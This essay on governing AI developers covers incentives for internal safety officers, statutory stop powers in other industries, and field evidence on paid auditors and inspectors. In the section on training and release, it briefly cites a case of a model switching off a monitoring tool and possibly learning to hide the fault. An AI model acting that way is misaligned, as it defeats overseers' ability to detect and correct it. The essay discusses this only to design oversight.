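Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be best even when the employer can measure one task well. They compare this with paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. The result relies on people doing some useful work without a bonus, which seems plausible for safety researchers. In slides for his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) blamed BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico on excessive incentives for output at the expense of safety.

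A company could also pay for safety, but only for what it can count. A bonus for each completed test would encourage many short tests, and a bonus for having few incidents would discourage reporting. Alternatively, the company could reduce the reward for the competing task by taking launch bonuses away from anyone who does safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and make each task the responsibility of one person. This favors a separate safety officer on a fixed salary, with no shares that depend on the launch. However, the product managers would still have their bonuses, which would give them a strong reason to pressure her.

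### The officer's decision in numbers

Suppose a safety officer thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm if the company releases it. If she stops the release, there is a 30% risk that the company pushes her out and she loses $2 million in pay and equity. If she allows the release and the harm happens, she faces a $1 million sanction. Stopping the release costs her $600,000 on average (30% of $2 million), while allowing it costs her $50,000 (5% of $1 million). If she considers only her own money, she allows the release. For conscience to change her mind, she would have to dread the harm as much as losing another $11 million.

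Now suppose that dismissal protection cuts the risk of losing her job to 3%, and the law doubles the sanction to $2 million. Stopping costs her $60,000 on average and silence costs $100,000, so she stops the release. In general, she stops it when

p > qL/S,

where p is the chance of harm, q is the chance that stopping costs her the job, L is what she would lose with it, and S is the sanction for passing a harmful release.

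| Risk of losing $2 million after stopping a release | Sanction for passing a harmful release | Chance of harm above which she stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1 million | 60% |
| 30% | $2 million | 30% |
| 3% | $1 million | 6% |
| 3% | $2 million | 3% |
| 3% | $20 million | 0.3% |

At a 5% chance of harm, neither the protection nor the doubled sanction would have been enough alone. The protection has a much larger effect, but a company can punish an officer without dismissing her, for instance by cutting her budget or leaving her out of meetings. If the delay also took $100,000 off the value of her shares, stopping would cost her $160,000 and she would stay silent again.

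The example assumes that harm always leads to the sanction. If a regulator could trace only half of the harms to the safety officer's decision, she would treat the $2 million sanction as $1 million and approve the 5% model.

### When an officer stops too much

With a $20 million sanction, the officer would stop a release even at a 0.5% risk, because staying silent would cost her $100,000 on average, while stopping it would cost her only $60,000. That is too cautious for the stakes in the eight-week example. The delay there costs society $600 million and removes nine tenths of the risk of a $100 billion harm, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.67%. With a $2 million sanction, she would act only above a 3% risk, so she would release a model with a 2% risk that the public would want to delay.

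A sanction of $9 million would lead the officer to the right decision on both models. As with fines on companies, a legislature would struggle to calculate that figure, and the officer might be unable to pay it.

The underlying problem is that the officer is penalized for a harmful release but not for a needless delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his patients' death rate down by refusing the sickest. They would judge a decision by whether the people making it disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. An officer who had done this could approve the 0.5% model without fearing a sanction if it caused harm. But she might also learn to write good records for bad decisions, so reviewers would need enough expertise to notice.

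Someone should also be able to lift a mistaken stop quickly. If the $600 million cost of the delay is spread evenly over eight weeks, each week costs $75 million. Stopping the low-risk model for the full eight weeks costs society a net $150 million, because the benefit of the extra testing offsets part of the cost. If a review panel lifts the stop after two weeks, before the tests are complete, society loses the same $150 million and gains no safety. Lifting the stop therefore reduces the loss only if the panel decides in less than two weeks.

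Making longer pauses harder to obtain can allow fast action without giving one person the final decision. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this approach for a single large project under a board with powers from Congress. Any staff member worried about an extreme and imminent risk could trigger a first pause, and longer ones would need increasingly senior approval. In a private company, senior managers have the most to gain from the launch, so an outside body should decide on extensions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this, along with a fast right of appeal.

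### Proposals for AI developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, writes that non-executive directors work part-time and rely on the executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The people who test a model are often the people who built it, and since a pause would be extremely costly, they have a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. A chief risk officer can tell the board that the risk is low, but the board cannot independently judge whether to believe this. Schuett therefore proposes an internal audit team, independent of senior management, that tells the board how far to trust such reports. The team could also receive concerns from staff who were afraid to raise them with their managers.

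The internal auditors would have no veto, but in Aghion and Tirole's model they would raise E, the chance that the board, which holds formal authority, learns the truth. This helps if the board wants to act on what it learns. Schuett recognizes that senior managers can capture internal auditors and that few people know both auditing and AI. He expects regulation to become necessary because developers should not "grade their own homework".

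Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compared types of internal audit. Audits of a model's behavior give the most direct evidence, but they go out of date quickly and can delay releases. Audits of who may approve or override a release cause less delay and stay valid for longer. Major models appear about every 110 days, so roughly three would come out between annual audits. Few developers had described such arrangements by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which risks they test for and how they will respond. Seven scored 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. Some may have had these arrangements without documenting them.

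Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, focuses more on who controls the safety staff. At OpenAI, a Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed that group after consulting the board. Its membership rotated every year, and the rules did not protect members from removal. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it depended for information on people he had chosen. A new Safety and Security Committee on the board did not remove that dependence.

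Caputo models his remedy on American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on government securities. He argues that these protections, together with a professional culture, let officials resist pressure from the president. He would give OpenAI's safety staff similar protection from removal, have the board approve their appointments, and pay them from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. These changes would lower both q and L in the officer's decision.

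The comparison is weakest on who can remove the protections. A company can withdraw its own rules, but a president can't cancel the Federal Reserve's independence alone because Congress granted it. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Caputo accepts that strong internal institutions might not be enough and that outside regulation would still be necessary.

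Rosenbacke and colleagues go furthest, proposing a supervisor who works inside the developer but can stop it. They draw on bank supervision, which they think works because the bank can't cut off the supervisor's pay, everyone knows the steps from a question to an order, and the supervisor has the power to act at the end of those steps. Developers that admit outside evaluators have so far given them access but none of these conditions. Developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that none of them pays its own supervisor. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop a developer from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

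Rosenbacke and colleagues would have developers begin by publishing who holds each power, then move to a contract and eventually a law. The contract's requirements to stop training or release would take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind. This addresses the race among those who join, but a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere, so the researchers consider a law necessary. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if developers adopted such a system.

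### Delay, responsibility and legitimacy

Each of these designs slows a developer down, even on models that turn out to be safe. Schuett replies that delay can be in a company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That is true of some releases, but not of those where the company's commercial interest conflicts with safety. Caputo accepts delay as a drawback of regulation. The delay may be acceptable if routine reviews are short. In the earlier example of a hundred models, finding the ten high-risk ones was worth $12 billion. Adding a three-day review to every release would cost about $3.2 billion, and an eleven-day review would cost nearly as much as the whole gain.

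Another objection is that a safety officer makes everyone else feel less responsible. Engineers may assume she will catch any problem, and managers can blame her if she doesn't. A committee can make this worse. If five members share the $2 million sanction equally, each faces $400,000, so at a 5% risk silence costs each member only $20,000 on average. If objecting carries a 3% risk of losing $2 million, or $60,000 on average, nobody objects, although a single officer would have stopped the release. Aghion and Tirole found a similar effect among co-owners, who may each leave the checking to the others.

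Rosenbacke and colleagues would deal with this by naming one person as the owner of each important decision and recording who supplied the evidence and who objected. They recognize that people who are too exposed to blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, so the record should also show what the managers knew. A law could keep the managers liable for anything they hid from the officer, so that they have a reason to inform her and she isn't blamed for facts she never saw.

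People can also question an unelected officer's right to overrule a company's chief executive. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of a consumer finance agency from removal by the president. Caputo sees the decision as part of a wider turn against independent agencies, but thinks the objection is weaker inside a company. A president is supposed to serve the public, so the dispute there is about how best to do that, whereas a developer's managers also pursue profits.

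That explains why the chief executive should not have the final word, but it doesn't show that the officer should. Her claim to the final word is stronger if a legislature has set the level of risk she enforces, as legislatures have done for some safety officers in other industries, and if she must give reasons that the company can challenge in court. An officer appointed under a contract would instead apply a standard that the developers had agreed among themselves.

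## Laws in other industries that let an insider stop the work

Laws in several industries give an insider a safety or compliance job that the employer can't freely redefine, but the powers vary widely. A ship's master can refuse to sail, and an EU drug company can't sell a batch of medicine until a named specialist has certified it. A data protection officer can only advise. A senior manager at a British bank has no special power to stop anything, but may have to answer personally when the bank breaks the rules.

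These laws show what a legislature can enact, but not whether it works. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and would rather a company admit that it has never stopped anything than describe its process.

### The ship's master

SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, protects a ship's master, or captain, from company interference in safety decisions. Regulation V/34-1, as quoted by shipinspection.eu, forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company and "any other person" from preventing or restricting a decision that the master considers necessary for safety of life or protection of the marine environment. The decision rests on the master's "professional judgement", so the master doesn't have to prove that the ship would otherwise have sunk. *Master's discretion* (2024), a guide for ships' officers, discusses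 this rule alongside XI-2/8, a SOLAS security rule that allows the master to refuse cargo or turn people away.

Britain put an earlier, narrower version of the rule into national law with *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, which protected decisions needed for safe navigation. The regulations restrained the company, but the master was still subject to public authorities because pilots and harbour masters kept their powers.

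The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which the SOLAS convention makes compulsory, requires a shipping company to state in its safety procedures that the ship's master has "overriding authority" to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention. The company must also name someone ashore who monitors safety and has direct access to top management. If an operations manager holds up a master's request for repairs, the master can take it to that person.

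The company appoints the master from people who hold a state certificate. Neither SOLAS nor the ISM Code expressly forbids the company to replace him after the voyage, so a master who often delays his ship may not be given another ship. He also has reason not to be reckless, because under British law a master whose neglect of duty endangers his ship can go to prison for up to two years. If he meets dangerous ice or a similar hazard, he must warn nearby ships and the authorities ashore.

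### Quality staff at nuclear plants

Since 1970, Appendix B to Part 50 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules has required nuclear plants to have a department that checks safety-related work and is separate from the people who do it. The current text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, requires that the checkers have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" and direct access to the managers they need.

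In Appendix B, the power to stop work comes partly from hold points, stages beyond which work may not continue until a designated representative consents. Plants must also keep defective parts out of use until someone has reviewed them. The phrase "stop work" doesn't appear in Appendix B, but slides in the files of the NRC (2009) quote the passage on the checkers' authority under the heading "Stop Work Authority". An industry standard is more explicit and lets quality staff hold further work or use until the company has resolved a defect, according to a comparison by EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors.

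The company decides where most hold points go, and it may accept a defective part after a documented review. Management can therefore overrule a quality inspector, but doing so leaves a written record that the regulator can inspect.

US nuclear rules give employees strong protection against retaliation, at least on paper. Under section 50.7 of the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, a company may not dismiss or otherwise punish an employee for reporting a possible violation to the NRC or the company, or for refusing to do something unlawful after pointing out the problem. The employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. The NRC can also fine the company or suspend its licence. No employment contract or settlement may discourage staff from talking to the NRC, which stations inspectors at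 some plants.

In 1984 one federal appeals court ruled that the statute behind this protection didn't cover a quality inspector who had complained only to his employer, while another court reached the opposite conclusion. Congress amended the statute in 1992 to cover internal complaints.

The protection depends on a rule being broken, so an engineer who objects to a dangerous but lawful plan has a much weaker case. The company may also still discipline staff for other legitimate reasons. It must tell the NRC within two working days about information it has identified as significant for public safety, but if it never draws that conclusion, it has nothing to report under this rule. Individual employees face penalties only for deliberate misconduct, so an inspector who makes an honest mistake has little to fear.

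The government may soon loosen these rules, which companies can't withdraw themselves because they are legally binding. The NRC (2026) proposed in July to let plants choose a different quality framework, as part of a package meant to speed up reactor licensing. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the alternative would scale requirements to the importance of the equipment and end NRC oversight of suppliers in some cases. The NRC estimated that the full package could save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion. The quality proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change finalized under the same executive order.

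### The Qualified Person in medicine

Under EU Directive 2001/83/EC, every medicine manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person permanently available. The company chooses this person, but the directive sets the qualifications. These are normally at least four years of university study in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years of experience with authorized manufacturers.

Before a batch of medicine goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and its marketing authorization. The marketing authorization is the licence in which a regulator has approved the medicine and its specification. The chief executive can't sign instead, so the batch stays in the warehouse if the Qualified Person does nothing.

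Production problems don't always make a batch unsafe. Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing guidelines allows the Qualified Person to certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the batch still meets its registered specifications. The company should first investigate thoroughly, correct the root cause and assess the possible effect on the medicine.

The directive does not prohibit the company from dismissing a Qualified Person who refuses to sign, and a large manufacturer may have another it can ask to sign. The company must inform the regulator immediately if it replaces the person unexpectedly. The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. Member states enforce the Qualified Person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and they may suspend a Qualified Person during disciplinary proceedings.

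### The data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires public bodies and companies that monitor people on a large scale, among others, to appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 gives this officer more independence than many people with a veto have. The organization must consult her early, give her access to its data and operations, and let her report directly to top management. It may not tell her how to do her tasks, or dismiss or penalize her for doing them.

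The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the position of data protection officers. In *Leistritz* (2022), it accepted a German law that lets an employer dismiss an officer only for just cause, even when the reason has nothing to do with her work, as long as the law doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), it held that an officer can't also have a job in which she decides why and how the organization processes personal data, since she would be checking her own decisions.

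The officer's independence protects only her ability to give an opinion. Under Article 39, she informs, advises and monitors, while the organization makes the decision and is liable for it. Managers may reject her advice, though EU guidelines recommend that they write down their reasons.

The GDPR gives the power to stop work to the regulator. Before starting high-risk processing, an organization must assess the risks and seek its data protection officer's advice. If the risk would remain high without further safeguards, Article 36 requires the organization to consult the regulator. The regulator has up to eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in complex cases, and can ban the processing. The officer is the regulator's contact point, so the regulator may ask her about advice that managers ignored. However, the organization itself judges whether the remaining risk is high enough to require consultation.

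### Senior managers in British finance

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a bank chooses its senior managers but needs a regulator's approval before they start, and a written statement sets out what each is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalize the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

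The burden of proof makes a large difference. In 2013 Parliament legislated to make managers show that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it required the regulator to show that they had not. The regulator can fine a manager any amount and ban them from the industry. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also face up to seven years in prison if they knew of the risk and their conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect.

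The regime doesn't give a chief risk officer a veto, and the chief executive or board can overrule her. But the EU's 2013 banking directive, which Britain also had to implement, requires a bank to get its board's approval before removing its head of risk. Senior managers must tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to be told, so staying silent can be a breach.

### How the powers differ

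| | Ship's master | Nuclear quality staff | Qualified Person | Data protection officer | UK senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Shipping company, from holders of a state certificate | Plant operator | Manufacturer, from people with the required qualifications | The organization | Financial firm, with the regulator's approval |
| What the person can stop | Sailing, loading or another action he judges unsafe | Work at a hold point, or use of a defective part | Sale of a batch, by not certifying it | Nothing | Nothing beyond ordinary management powers |
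| Who may override | Nobody in the company; public authorities keep their own powers | Management, through a documented review | Only another Qualified Person can certify instead | Management | Chief executive or board |
| Protection against dismissal | None expressly in SOLAS or the ISM Code | Ban on retaliation for reporting possible violations | None in the directive, but the company must report an unexpected replacement | Ban on dismissal for doing the job | None in the regime itself; banking rules protect heads of risk |
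| Personal liability | Criminal penalties under national law | Penalties for deliberate misconduct | Professional discipline or suspension; national law may add more | None under the GDPR for the organization's violations | Fines and bans; prison in extreme cases |
| Direct line to the regulator | Must report certain dangers | May contact the NRC freely | Keeps a register open to inspectors | Is the official contact point | Must disclose what the regulator would expect to know |

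Either a veto or a duty to certify can let an insider keep a product off the market. If the insider does nothing, work continues under a veto but cannot proceed under a duty to certify.

In the earlier example, ten of a hundred AI models are high-risk, and an officer has time to investigate only twenty of the hundred. If she has a veto, the company releases the other eighty unexamined, including eight high-risk ones on average. If the company needs her certificate to release a model, those eighty wait. If each waits eight weeks for full testing, society gains $9.6 billion from the eight high-risk models and loses $10.8 billion on the other 72. Certification does worse than a veto here because the company hasn't given the officer enough staff. With enough staff to review models quickly, she could catch all ten high-risk ones without delaying the rest for long.

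The officer also signs each certificate, so the regulator can easily trace an approval to her. The certificate gives managers a reason to bring her evidence.

If an insider can only give advice, the managers still make the decision. A written warning can influence them, because it makes it hard to claim later that nobody knew of the risk. But when commercial incentives conflict with safety, they can read the warning and release the model anyway.

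Answerability puts the pressure on the product manager himself. As with fines on companies, a penalty that applies only after a disaster would have to be very large. Suppose delaying a model would lose him a $2 million bonus and cut the chance of disaster by 1.8 percentage points. The penalty would have to exceed about $110 million to change his mind, and few managers could pay that. If he is instead liable for skipping a required test, with a 50% chance of having to pay, a penalty just above $4 million is enough. The British regime is closer to this second design because it penalizes managers over a breach of the rules, whether or not a bank collapses.

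### Training, internal use and release

Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that older safeguards are not evidence of what would work for AI, because they dealt with slower technologies and with risks that people could mostly describe in advance. Risks that are hard to describe in advance are a serious problem for certification. The Qualified Person checks a batch of medicine against the specification for a product that a regulator has already approved. A new AI model is more like a new medicine than a new batch, and there is no agreed specification for a safe model.

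An officer could still certify narrower facts before a release: that the company ran every required test and reported all the results, that no result crossed a set threshold, and that the model going on sale is the one the company tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose defining a review before it begins, as medical researchers do when they register what counts as success before a trial. Otherwise the company could set the pass mark after seeing its model's score.

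In the eight-week case, a model switched off a monitoring tool and nobody knew why. When the officer could sign the certificate would depend on its wording. If she only had to confirm that the company had run its tests, she could sign at once. Under a rule like the EU's on deviations, she would have to wait until the company had found the cause. Even then, she might have to judge whether the fix had removed the fault or only trained the model to hide it, and she could not settle that using any current specification.

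Nuclear-style hold points suit AI training better than a certificate issued at the start, because training lasts for months and a danger can appear partway through. The developer might need an internal safety authority's consent before it exceeds a set amount of computing power or gives the model access to the internet. Pausing leaves expensive computers idle, but the developer can usually resume from a saved copy. A regulator should approve the hold points, since a developer that chose its own could leave out the inconvenient ones.

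A developer's internal use of AI has no launch date and often no clear stages. Staff can give AI agents new permissions at any time, and outsiders may never hear of it. Someone inside therefore needs a power like the ship master's to stop the work at once on professional judgment. This power is useful while standards are unsettled because it doesn't depend on an agreed definition of "safe". But a master shares the danger with his crew, and courts can compare his decision with long-established practice at sea. AI safety officers have no comparable tradition, which strengthens the case for keeping the first stop short and having outsiders review it quickly.

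On American offshore oil and gas installations, any worker can stop work that poses an imminent danger, but only a designated person in charge can decide, in writing, that it is safe to resume. Rosenbacke and colleagues list this rule among their precedents. At an AI developer, the person who decides whether work can resume should not belong to the launch team. Another possibility comes from American aviation law, which lets manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on the regulator's behalf.

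The data protection officer's independence and the British manager's liability would both help these powers work. A law could require that the regulator receive every safety warning that managers reject, so that the company doesn't decide which ones are serious enough to report. It could also make a named executive answerable for giving the safety officer complete test results.

A law against dismissing the officer would need different wording from the nuclear rule, which mainly protects people who report violations. At an AI developer, the most worrying result may not violate anything. The officer in the eight-week case, for example, has found behavior that no law prohibits. To protect her, the law would have to cover her decision to stop the work, provided she made it in good faith and recorded her reasons.

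## Field experiments on inspectors and paid auditors

A regulator, like an internal safety officer, can't make good use of a veto if the test results it sees are false. Many regulators rely on third-party auditors, outside firms that check whether a company is following the rules. The company usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose a client. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of having someone else choose the auditor.

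### Paid auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat contains India's two most polluted industrial clusters. In 1996 its High Court responded to weak government inspections by requiring heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. A certified auditor had to visit each plant three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and send a report to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. A plant that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

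Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper one would have cost roughly $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results. The regulator considered the reports useless and hardly reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to end the audit requirement, complaining that the regulator never followed up.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system during 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire a private auditor, and randomly placed 233 of them in a new system while 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

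1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

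Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions in both groups.

### Reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as compliant. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

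Under the new system that figure fell to about 5%, a drop of roughly 80%. Some auditors still misreported results, since 39% of the particle readings in audits were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Several audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when a plant was in the new system than when the plant had hired it. The firm's skills were the same in both, so the false reports came mainly from its incentives. This matters for AI because developers often defend their evaluators by citing their expertise.

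About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants themselves. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

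The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, which faced the most severe penalties if an auditor reported honestly. When the regulator found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were severe, such as a closure warning or an order to cut off the power, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit. Accurate audits made detection more likely, but this had little effect on a plant that expected only a letter if the regulator found out. Reporting an AI developer's bad test result may have equally little effect if the regulator can't order the developer to stop or impose large fines.

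Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of around $7,300. According to 3ie, a funder of the research, the regulator's leaders approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes new guidelines from 2015 that require random assignment. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

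### Which part made the difference

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and some parts would probably not have worked alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid a fixed fee. Back-checks would also be weaker, since a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

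The higher fee can't explain the result by itself. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost auditors about $520 more per plant than making up the readings, while the new system paid them only about $420 more.

There are some clues about the other parts. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers introduced it for everyone in the new system at once, so some other change at that time might explain the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a recent back-check there, presumably because they realized that someone might check their work at those plants too.

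These findings are weaker than the main result. A legislature that copied only one feature, such as a central fund that pays whichever auditor a developer picks, could not cite the Gujarat experiment as proof that the feature would work alone.

### Why more inspections did less

Alongside the audit reform, the same researchers tested more frequent government inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, with the regulator required to assign the extra visits at random, improved compliance only slightly.

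The extra visits were assigned at random, so most went to plants that were not among the worst violators. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Its inspections therefore found more of the extreme violators than the random ones did. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation and is less certain than the trial's direct result. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much plants polluted, so with better information it could have chosen better still.

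A captured regulator that is free to choose its targets can avoid inspecting companies it favors. Random checks limit that risk and stop companies from predicting what inspectors will examine. An AI regulator could investigate the models and test results that worry it most and rerun a random share of the other tests. The Gujarat trials don't show what the right mix would be.

### Workplace inspections in California

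Inspectors often visit a workplace after a serious accident. Injuries then tend to fall back to their usual level even without an inspection, which makes the inspection look more effective than it was. Random selection avoids this problem, and California's workplace safety regulator chose some sites in dangerous industries for inspection at random between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these sites with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

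In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own logs, because inspectors make companies keep better logs, which can make a site seem to become more dangerous. Reported AI incidents could likewise rise after a strict regulator arrives simply because developers report more of them.

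The inspections did not clearly harm businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Employment was an estimated 2.7% higher at inspected firms and sales 0.2% higher, but both differences could be due to chance. The plausible range for employment ran from a 0.5% loss to a 5.8% gain, so large job losses are unlikely. The range for sales was wider, from an 8.4% loss to an 8.8% gain, so a substantial loss of sales can't be ruled out.

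The same researchers then studied a much larger federal program covering 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% in the analysis the researchers had specified in advance. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The estimate may be too low because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected.

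Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later put the reduction at 9% over five years in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where visits would help most. Simply choosing the sites with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. As in Gujarat, the effect of inspections depended heavily on which sites the regulator chose.

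These studies are weaker evidence about conflicts between profit and safety than they first appear. Levine estimated that each California inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. If that is right, many of the safety improvements may have paid for themselves, and the inspectors were partly showing firms what was already in their interest. Pollution in Gujarat is closer to a real conflict, because the plant pays to clean its water while the harm from dirty water falls mainly on other people.

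### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), outside assessors usually got access to a developer's confidential information by signing a custom contract with the developer. The developer could strongly influence when they did the work, what they examined and what they published. Several proposals would replace this arrangement.

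| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What a lenient checker could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Its certificate, though the regulator rarely looked |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | Central pool | Pay, after a back-check |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer | The developer | Its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Probably the developer | The developer, through premiums | Money, up to the policy limit |
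| Supervised industry body | The law | All members, through fees | Its decisions, if the supervising agency overturns them |
| Public inspectors | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | Public trust |

Under Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", the government would set safety outcomes and license private organizations to check whether developers meet them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these organizations. Supporters argue that private verifiers would understand the technology better than a government agency does, and that competition would keep their methods up to date. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers.

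AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier. Gujarat's old system worked the same way. Its auditors were dishonest even though they could lose their certificates, which weakens any reply that the threat of losing a licence would keep AI verifiers honest. Supporters can better reply that AI verifiers would be few and well known, so they would have more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to be accurate, and they found some evidence that a reputation for accuracy raised an auditor's price even in Gujarat. But they think recent American history shows that these incentives aren't enough without regulatory oversight.

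Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that to know whether the verifiers are right, the government would have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating their work. The back-checks suggest that it might not need to duplicate much, since the Gujarat reform worked with only a fifth of readings repeated. The government would still need staff and computers capable of repeating any of the tests.

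Brundage and colleagues also favor private auditors, but with more safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and wait before taking a job at a developer. A nonprofit body with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The model is the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Congress provided for that board in 2002 but still let companies hire their own auditors. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the outcome.

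Disclosure would have done little in Gujarat, where regulators, auditors and plants all knew who paid the auditors and agreed that the reports were unreliable. The standard terms could do more if they prevented companies from shopping for auditors. Brundage and colleagues also recognize that payment is a problem, and call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

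#### Insurers

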